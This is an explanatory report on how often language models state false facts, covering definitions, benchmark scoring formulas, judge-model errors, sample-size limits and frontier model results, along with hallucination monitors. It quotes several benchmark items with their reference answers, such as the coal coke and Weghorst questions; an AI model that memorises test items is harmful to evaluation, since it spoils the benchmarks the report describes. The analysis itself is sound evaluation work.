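# How often language models still get facts wrong, and how much of it monitoring can catch

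## What a hallucination is, and what monitoring means here

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers to factual questions tend to sound equally fluent and confident whether they are right or wrong. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the term similarly and gives an example. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

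One question from a test of 6,000 specialist questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows what the definition covers. What is the higher heating value of coal coke (the energy it releases when burned), in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place? The reference answer is 24.8. *AA-Omniscience* uses this question to illustrate its four grades.

| Response | Grade | Hallucination? |
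|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | No |
| 25 | Partly correct | No: accurate, but less precise than the question required |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | Yes |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted | No: an abstention |

An abstention is a response that gives no specific answer. It belongs in the definition because every model could have abstained, including the one that wrote 28.0. Before asking the question, Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

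Whether an answer counts as correct, partly correct or wrong depends on grading rules, which are imperfect. In AA-Omniscience, another language model grades the answers using written instructions. Under those instructions, "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. An answer of 100.2 million is correct against a reference of 100 million, but 28.1 million against 28 million is only partly correct. An answer of 28.0 for coal coke is still wrong, but such rules may partly explain a difference of a point or so between two models.

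### Factual error and unfaithfulness

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations disconnected from the source sentence. Researchers in automatic summarisation then applied it to passages that the original document did not support, even if those passages happened to be true. The word later came to include false claims about the world. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) now distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with a document the user supplied or add something it does not support.

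An answer can be true without being faithful to the text the model was given, or vice versa. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. If the model instead summarised the same text and repeated 2001, the summary would be faithful but false. A reader who relied on it would come away with the wrong date, although the model had done what the task required.

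Liu and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices that graders often leave unstated: which source counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Their example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who grades summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who grades general knowledge might call it correct.

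The difference is large for published figures. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, runs a hallucination leaderboard that researchers and buyers often cite. In the newer version, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles and is told to use only the text provided, not its own knowledge. A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by Vectara's researchers, states that its main subject is faithfulness in summarisation. But the company's announcement of the new leaderboard refers to "factual accuracy", which may lead readers to mistake the percentages for the rate of false answers to questions.

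Hallucination rates from different tests cannot be compared directly. Vectara reported a rate above 10% for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, when it summarised documents. Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for the same model at a high reasoning setting, but on questions it had to answer from memory, and as a share of a different total. *FaithBench* (2024), which drew its material from Vectara's leaderboard, classes some hallucinations in summaries as "benign", meaning that the source does not contain them but common sense or world knowledge supports them. A test of faithfulness can therefore penalise a true addition, and it can also pass a false date if the source contains the same error.

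### Hard cases

Some responses are hard to classify using a definition as short as "a false statement presented as fact", and researchers have classified them differently.

In late 2024, a user asks a model about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data ends in September 2023, so it answers Tokyo, 2021, instead of Paris. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model had access to in training or in the question. It classifies the error as a factuality problem. The distinction matters to developers because giving the model current documents will correct an outdated answer, while teaching it to abstain does not supply the newer information.

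This distinction is hard to apply from outside, though, because one has to know what the training data contained. Even Bang and colleagues have to assume that it included Wikipedia. Using the training data as the standard also has an odd result, which is that *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) classes even a factually correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. To find out how often a model tells its users something false, it is better to compare its answers with the facts, and by that standard the Tokyo answer is an error. Test designers mostly avoid such cases. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a set of 4,326 short questions, includes only those whose answers do not change over time. Jackson and colleagues write context such as a version number into the question itself.

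A model can hallucinate by accepting a false premise in a question. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic benchmark of 827 questions, includes the question "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?", which falsely assumes that the country was under colonial rule. A response that names a year is a hallucination, while one that rejects the assumption is correct. "I don't know" is an abstention, which is less useful than a correction but asserts nothing false.

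Models differ widely in how often they hallucinate about things that do not exist. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation* page describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The strongest models produced moderate or extensive hallucinations on at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest on about 65%. Scoring the same replies under a stricter rule, which also counts claims of only limited knowledge about the species, gives a range of roughly 0.5% to 92%.

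The rules conflict on hedged wrong answers. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored, while admitting doubt, is incorrect under OpenAI's rules, which disregard the hedge. Alansari and Luqman would call a cautious wrong answer an error but not a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. They don't extend this leniency to phrases such as "many people believe". Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their definition unless the model attaches a number that can be checked.

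The grading instructions of AA-Omniscience suggest a workable line between abstaining and answering wrongly. In their example, a model is asked who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. It says it does not know, then names two people it might have been, one of whom is right. The instructions grade this response "not attempted". So a response that professes ignorance and lists candidates is an abstention, while one that settles on a specific wrong answer is a wrong answer, even if it includes "I think". A strict reading of "presented as fact" would excuse some of these hedged errors, but published error rates mostly count them.

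**A right answer with an invented citation.** Suppose a model correctly dates the discovery of the schistosomiasis worm to 1851 but cites a journal article that does not exist. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, one false claim makes the whole response a hallucination. The closest rule in Alansari and Luqman's scheme is "partial hallucination": the response counts as not hallucinated, and the annotators record the invented span separately. It is sensible to judge each claim separately, counting the date as correct and the citation as a hallucination.

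This kind of error rarely appears in short-answer tests. AA-Omniscience requires the answer alone, so there is no citation to check. Alansari and Luqman also asked for brief answers and found that partial hallucinations were rare. Their table gives the rates as percentages between 0.00 and 0.04, which cannot be right, because one question in 827 is already 0.12%. If the figures are actually fractions, they run from 0 to about 4% of answers. The rate is then about 3% for Claude Opus, with around 25 words per answer, and about 1% for GPT-5, with around 8. Longer answers give a model more room to invent, so a rate from one-line answers probably understates the false claims in a page of prose.

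### Memory, search and size

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine what text the model produces. A closed-book answer draws only on the parameters, without search or supplied documents. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA both test models this way. A model with search sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and writes its answer from them. Google DeepMind's factuality tests measure closed-book answering and answering with search separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives each its own column, alongside columns for faithfulness to a document and questions about images.

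Search helps most when a page somewhere contains the answer. It also brings unfaithfulness into factual questions, since a model can misread an accurate page or correctly repeat an inaccurate one. Memory still matters, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently. A closed-book error rate is best read as a measure of the knowledge stored in the model and how well the model recognises the limits of that knowledge. A user with search switched on will probably see fewer errors on the same questions.

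An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The number in its name often gives its size, so Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B has about 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. At the common two bytes per parameter, the Nvidia model takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, while the Meta model takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs data-centre hardware. Most developers of proprietary models do not publish parameter counts, which is presumably why Artificial Analysis, the firm behind AA-Omniscience, plots errors against size only for open-weight models.

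A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, regardless of its parameter count. Claude 4.1 Opus led the AA-Omniscience ranking in November 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revision of October 2026, a version of Gemini 4 leads, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Vectara separates small models from large ones at 32 billion parameters, which is an arbitrary but useful threshold. Open-weight models are not necessarily small, and one Llama model has 405 billion parameters.

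### Monitors

A monitor is a system that checks a model's answer during or after generation and flags, blocks or corrects suspected errors. Some monitors use signals from the answering model, such as the probabilities it assigned to its words or the agreement between several attempts at the same question. Others compare the answer with outside documents.

Monitoring is harder than grading. The grader of the coal coke question has the reference answer and only needs to compare 28.0 with 24.8. A monitor in a live product has no reference answer; if one were available, nobody would need to ask the model. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, is also used as a monitor. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the company's platform returns a consistency score with every query. Because that score measures agreement with the supplied text, a summary that repeats the text's incorrect founding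 year for Google, 2001, should pass.

A monitor's usefulness depends on its recall, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a monitor flags 150 of those along with 80 of the 800 correct ones, its recall is 75% and its false alarm rate is 10%.

The error rate and the share of errors that monitoring catches both depend on which errors the testers count. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general, so it uses two kinds of test. One is a data set in which people marked where answers conflict with a supplied text. The other consists of three tasks from HalluLens that test models without such a text. A monitor that catches contradictions of a document well may do badly on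 questions answered from memory.

Neither figure means much without the other, because a monitor can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Most monitors produce a score, and whoever runs them chooses the cut-off. If Vectara raised HHEM's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the detector would flag all the summaries it flags now and probably some more, including good ones. Even a false alarm rate that sounds low can be a burden when most answers are right. In the example above, the 10% false alarm rate produces 80 needless warnings alongside 150 justified ones, so a user who checks every warning finds nothing wrong about a third of the time.

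## How a hallucination rate is calculated

Most published hallucination rates for question answering are the number of wrong answers divided by some total, but the total varies. For one model on one test, the choice of total can change the rate from 26% to 54%.

### Four measures from one set of answers

In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 wrongly, and abstained on the other 52. The older o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 wrongly, and abstained on one.

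| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error share | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate when answering | wrong ÷ questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Non-correct hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |

The first model attempted 48 questions (22 correct + 26 wrong) and got 26 of them wrong, which is 54%. It failed to give the correct answer to 78 questions (26 wrong + 52 not attempted), and 26 out of 78 is 33%. Unlike SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience has a grade for partly correct answers, which belong in the denominator of both rates.

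A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. The hallucination rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore 26% by OpenAI's method and 33% by Artificial Analysis's.

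The error rate when answering is the most useful of the four for a user who already has an answer, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. It is also the baseline for a monitor, since an abstention contains nothing false to catch. gpt-5-thinking-mini looks much less impressive on this measure. It abstained on half the questions and still got more than half of the rest wrong.

The gap between measures can be even wider. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a cleaned version of OpenAI's questions. Of all the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% and answered 55.3% correctly, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and answered 19.2% correctly. From these figures, the two models' error rates when answering are almost the same, at 44% and 46%. But their non-correct hallucination rates, which count wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions,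 are 98% and 20%. Gemini still has the higher net score (correct answers minus wrong ones), by 12 to 3.

The non-correct hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer. A model that answered 95 questions correctly and 5 wrongly would have a rate of 100%, because it never abstained. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If gpt-5-thinking-mini learned the answers to 26 of the 52 questions on which it abstained, and nothing else changed, it would still give 26 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 33% to 50%.

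Multiplying this hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the error share. For example, Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

The net score depends on how heavily the scorer penalizes a wrong answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggested this kind of score in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that describes SimpleQA. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses however many points the scorer chooses. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at one point, which gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4. They also consider half a point, which would give it +9. The nine-point penalty that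 Wei and colleagues use as an example would give it −212. With that penalty, a model needs to get at least 90% of its attempted questions right to avoid a negative score, and none of the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 did.

A model that refused every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience ranking. None of those models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

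SimpleQA's own main score is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + 2 × wrong + abstained), which gives about 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. Under this formula, a model can raise its F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score, or about 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that guessing can raise the score, but they give a higher threshold of 50%.

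### Claims and whole responses

The measures above suit questions with one short answer. A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, and a tester can count either the false claims or the responses with at least one false claim.

The same model can have a much higher hallucination rate when errors are counted per response rather than per claim. If a share p of claims is false and the errors are independent, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n claims are true. If 1% of claims are false, a response with 20 claims has about an 18% chance of containing an error, and a response with 100 claims has about a 63% chance.

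However, errors are not independent, partly because claims within a response build on one another. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist who is not widely known, asked a range of models for his biography and checked every claim from his own knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the wrong year, university and subject for his doctorate. A model that has placed someone at the wrong university is likely to add further details that fit the mistake.

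Models are also much more accurate on some topics than others. Suppose that 90% of responses concern familiar topics, with 0.1% of claims false, and 10% concern obscure ones, with 9.1% false. Overall, 1% of claims are still false. But the share of 20-claim responses with at least one error falls from 18% to about 10%, because the errors are concentrated in the responses about obscure topics.

An average error rate of 1% per claim only loosely limits the share of responses that contain an error. In 1,000 responses of 20 claims each, 200 claims would be false. These could affect as many as 20% of responses, if each were in a different response, or as few as 1%, if they filled ten responses entirely. The formula assumes errors are independent, which gives a result close to the upper limit, so it tends to overstate how many responses are affected and understate how many false claims each affected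 response contains.

A single study may report both kinds of rate. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had 17 practitioners review the output of eleven models on life cycle assessment, the accounting of a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. The reviewers judged that 37% of responses contained inaccurate or misleading information. Some models also invented up to 40% of their citations. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the 37% counts every response with at least one misleading sentence, while the 40% is a share of citations.

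Even a rate per citation leaves a choice open. Donaldson and colleagues calculate a share for each response and then average the shares, so a response with one citation carries as much weight as a response with nine. If the single citation is invented and the nine are real, the average is 50%, although only one citation in ten is invented. (Their printed formula actually divides the correct citations by the total, so the published rates are presumably one minus that figure.)

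### How test makers write and check the questions

A hallucination rate also depends on the questions in the test. Test makers choose questions that models often get wrong, because questions that every model can answer do not separate good models from bad ones.

For SimpleQA, OpenAI hired people to write questions and supply a web page supporting each answer. Each question had to have a single answer. The writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because the answer could be Chicago or a law firm, so they had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models trained at different times could be compared fairly.

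The writers then checked each question against four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, they had to write a different question. SimpleQA's error rates therefore apply to questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and a user asking ordinary questions should see fewer errors. This selection might also have made the test unfairly hard for OpenAI's own models. Wei and colleagues tested Claude models as a check, and the questions were not easy for those models either.

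A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. It also required sources from at least two different websites. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the questions. For 28 of them, the third person's answer differed from the reference answer because the question or the reference answer was faulty. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. One faulty question asked for a distance between cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at a Canadian exhibition, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

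The more serious weakness was repetition. Haas and colleagues, at Google, found that 119 of the 4,326 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that happened to know Colombian local history, or happened not to, would gain or lose almost three points from that alone. Their SimpleQA Verified cuts the set down in stages:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
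| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove non-numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 |
| Remove numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
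| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers. One question asks for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. An answer of 2,111,532 was wrong under the old rules. They gave such questions an acceptable range, which is about 5% either way for this one. Adding these ranges to the reference answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%, with no change in the model or the questions.

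The grading instructions from OpenAI and from Haas and colleagues also differ on lists of guesses. Suppose a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and offers three possible pairs of names without choosing one. OpenAI grades this as incorrect. Haas and colleagues grade it as not attempted, which lowers the error share of any model that tends to answer this way.

Choosing hard questions also introduces bias. When several questions were similar, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The selection probably explains part of the lower scores, because it removed questions that GPT-4o could answer and may have removed some that the newer Claude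 models could answer too.

AA-Omniscience uses software for most of the question writing. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent running on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative publications, turned them into questions, then filtered and revised them. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, since many cases would fit the original. It discarded a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page instead of the subject.

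This approach makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions. Jackson and colleagues describe human review of the results but do not report what share of the questions are faulty, which is estimated at 3% for SimpleQA. They warn that GPT-5 may have phrased the questions in a way that suits other models in its family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain.

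Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published as a sample of version 1. It also corrected some ambiguous or incorrect questions and added new ones. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

Removing easy questions is enough to produce such a drop. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20, has an error share of 20% and a net score of 40. If the test maker removes 30 questions that the model got right, its error share rises to 29% and its net score falls to 14. Its non-correct hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes correct answers. The rate is therefore less sensitive to how many easy questions a test contains, which is an advantage over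 the error share.

Publishing questions also risks developers training models on them, deliberately or not. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public questions with their scores on the private ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there was no sign at launch that models had an advantage on them.

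### When the judge makes mistakes

In all three tests, the grader is itself a language model, known as a judge model, and it can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Its sensitivity is the equivalent of a monitor's recall: the share of wrong answers that it grades as wrong. Its specificity is the share of right answers that it grades as right, or one minus the false alarm rate. If testers know both figures, they can correct the observed error rate:

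true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge fails 90% of wrong answers (a sensitivity of 0.90) and passes 95% of right ones (a specificity of 0.95), and it fails 8% of a model's answers overall. The true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are wrong, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also fails 5% of the 965 right answers, so about 48 of the 80 answers it counts as hallucinations are actually correct.

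The formula applies only to answers that are either right or wrong, so abstentions must be excluded first. The judge in this example overstates error rates below a third and understates those above it, so an observed rate of 75% would correspond to a true rate of 82%. Judge error therefore matters little when comparing o4-mini's 76% with gpt-5-thinking-mini's 54%, but it can more than double a rate below 10%.

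Grading mistakes can inflate a measured error rate, as they did when Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA. Their ChatGPT-based grader marked 56 of a third person's 1,000 answers as wrong, but the researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were right. Correcting these mistakes lowers the error rate from 5.6% to 4.1%, assuming the grader passed no wrong answers. The grader failed only about 1.6% of the right answers, but these made up more than a quarter of the errors it reported.

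The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's specificity. In the example with an observed rate of 8%, a specificity of 0.97 would give a true rate of 5.7%, and one of 0.93 would give 1.2%. At 0.91 the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed specificity must be too low. To tell 0.93 from 0.97 reliably, testers have to grade several hundred correct answers by hand. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. This result is reassuring when error rates are around 50%, but the sample is too small to validate the grader for rates around 2%.

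Different judge models can produce quite different error counts. Monperrus gave five models a list of the false claims he had already found and asked them which ones appeared in each biography, which is easier than finding errors unaided. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the false claims, and 99% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 found 92%, but only 72% of its flags were correct. For every 100 real errors, Gemini would report about 89 and Claude about 128.

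An inaccurate judge can still produce a plausible total, so judges have to be compared on individual answers. GPT-4o mini found only 34% of the false claims, and a quarter of its flags were correct. Yet it would report about 134 errors for every 100 real ones, almost exactly as many as GPT-5.2, which found 88% of the false claims.

Artificial Analysis has changed the judge for AA-Omniscience more than once. The first version used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than three other models did. In August 2026, the company replaced a later Gemini model with GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the judges of two other tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than one point, though one rose by 2.7. The index combines several tests, so these figures do not show how much the new judge changed the hallucination rates.

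When errors are rare, reviewers can avoid much of this problem. The judge flags few answers, so they can read all of them, as Wei and colleagues did with their 56, and then check a random sample of the answers that passed to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A false reference answer can produce errors even when the grading is perfect. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, while a model that abstains is not. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a model that knew every fact could still be marked wrong up to 3% of the time. This hardly matters for o4-mini, whose error share is 75%, but an error share of 2% or 3% on the original SimpleQA could come entirely from faulty questions.

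Hard questions are probably more likely to be faulty. Models tend to be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty ones. If 3% of questions are faulty, and models fail all of these and half of the sound ones, about 6% of the failed questions are faulty. This may help explain why Haas and colleagues, who had already favoured questions that three models got wrong, removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because of conflicting sources or ambiguity. They may also have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI.

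Repairing the questions makes a test easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% over the three steps that dealt with conflicting sources and numerical ranges. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%. This is almost the same as the model's 55.1% on the original SimpleQA only because the rise and fall offset each other.

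### How many questions a low rate needs

Chance also limits what a test can show. A model that makes no errors in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and 5% is the usual cut-off for ruling a possibility out. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no errors in n trials, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that a model is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, testers would need about 3,000 answers without an error.

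Monperrus reports that 13 models made no false claims when writing his biography and concludes that "zero-hallucination is achievable". But each model wrote only one biography, and by the same calculation, one biography without errors is compatible with a model that makes errors in up to 95% of its biographies. The result shows that a model can write an accurate biography of one obscure person, but doesn't show that it usually does.

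The same problem affects comparisons between models. Donaldson and colleagues collected 168 reviews of eleven models, or about 15 per model. If reviewers find fault with 6 out of 15 responses, the observed rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from about 16% to 68%. Their figure of 37% across all the models is much more reliable than any ranking of individual models.

Larger tests have smaller margins of error. At an error share of 26%, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points either way on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and about 2.7 points on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. The number of answers needed grows quickly when error rates are low. To distinguish a model with a 1% error rate from one with 0.5%, testers would need roughly 4,700 answers from each, if they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference and give the two models different questions.

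The non-correct hallucination rate is calculated only from responses that are not correct. If a model answers two thirds of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly, the rate is based on only 1,000 responses. Results by topic are even less reliable, because 3,000 questions over 42 topics is about 71 per topic. A model that makes no errors on 71 questions about taxation could still have a true error rate of 4% on that topic. Jackson and colleagues consider the 600 questions they published from the first version sufficient for an overall score but too few for results by domain.

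Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times for a sample of models and found that the net score barely moved. Its standard deviation was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be less than half a point on the published scale. This shows that the models and the judge behave consistently on those 6,000 questions, but repeating the test does not measure how much the score would change with a different 6,000.

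The rule of thumb also assumes that trials are independent, but claims in long answers are not. A tester who checks 300 claims and finds no errors may have read only 15 biographies of 20 claims each. If false claims cluster in the same biographies, the sample is closer to 15 trials than to 300. Finding no errors would then rule out only the possibility that more than about 18% of biographies contain false claims.

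## Rates measured in frontier models

The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at the start of November 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Earlier that year, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 60% for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models available. Neither model could search the web. Both figures can be correct because the two tests involve different tasks and define a hallucination differently.

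### AA-Omniscience since its launch

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues attributed Claude's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the other two models' high positions mainly to how many questions they answered correctly. Claude led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

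Scores rose quickly after that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, mostly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Jackson and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra first with 44 in September.

The scores above come from the original 6,000 questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and on 1 November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The scores of 44 and 54 are not directly comparable because the question set changed. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 over the year probably understates the improvement.

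A different model leads on each of the three main measures. Carbon has the best net score, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Carbon (11%) and Cohere's Command A+ (14%). At least one news report attributed the 4% rate to Carbon, but Artificial Analysis lists it for Argon.

### Knowledge or abstention

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining often, regardless of how much it knows. The error share, (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate, reflects both how much the model knows and how often it abstains.

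Artificial Analysis's headline figures often omit one of the two inputs, but it can be calculated from the other input and the net score. The net score is accuracy minus error share, so accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate), with all values as fractions. For Carbon, this gives (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59% accuracy. In the table, "≈" marks calculated values.

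| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong (error share) | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | ≈12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | ≈36% | ≈31% | ≈33% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1, April 2026 | 57% | ≈37% | ≈6% | ≈86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | ≈69% |
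| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, November 2026 | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% |

The published figures are rounded, so most of the figures calculated from them could be off by about one percentage point, and Fable's hallucination rate could be off by about four.

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Fable answers nearly every question, while Carbon abstains or gives a partial answer on more than a third. If Fable abstained as often as Carbon does when it lacks the answer, its share of wrong answers would fall from 22% to about 3.5%.

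Which of the two is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of one point, as in the net score, Carbon wins easily. Fable would lead only if the penalty were less than about half of what a correct answer earned. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the weight in the company's overall index and the hallucination rate 5%. Carbon still leads with those weights, earning about 10.3 of the 15 available points to Fable's 8.4.

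Argon's 4% hallucination rate comes mainly from abstention. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. Together, the two figures imply that the model answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly and only 2% to 4% wrongly. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the rest, at least about half of the questions.

The same was true a year earlier of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate at launch (the announcement gives both 26% and 28%). Haiku was not among the three models with a positive net score, so it can't have answered more than about 22% of the questions correctly. Its error share was therefore at least 20%, several times Carbon's, even though it abstained on most of what it did not know.

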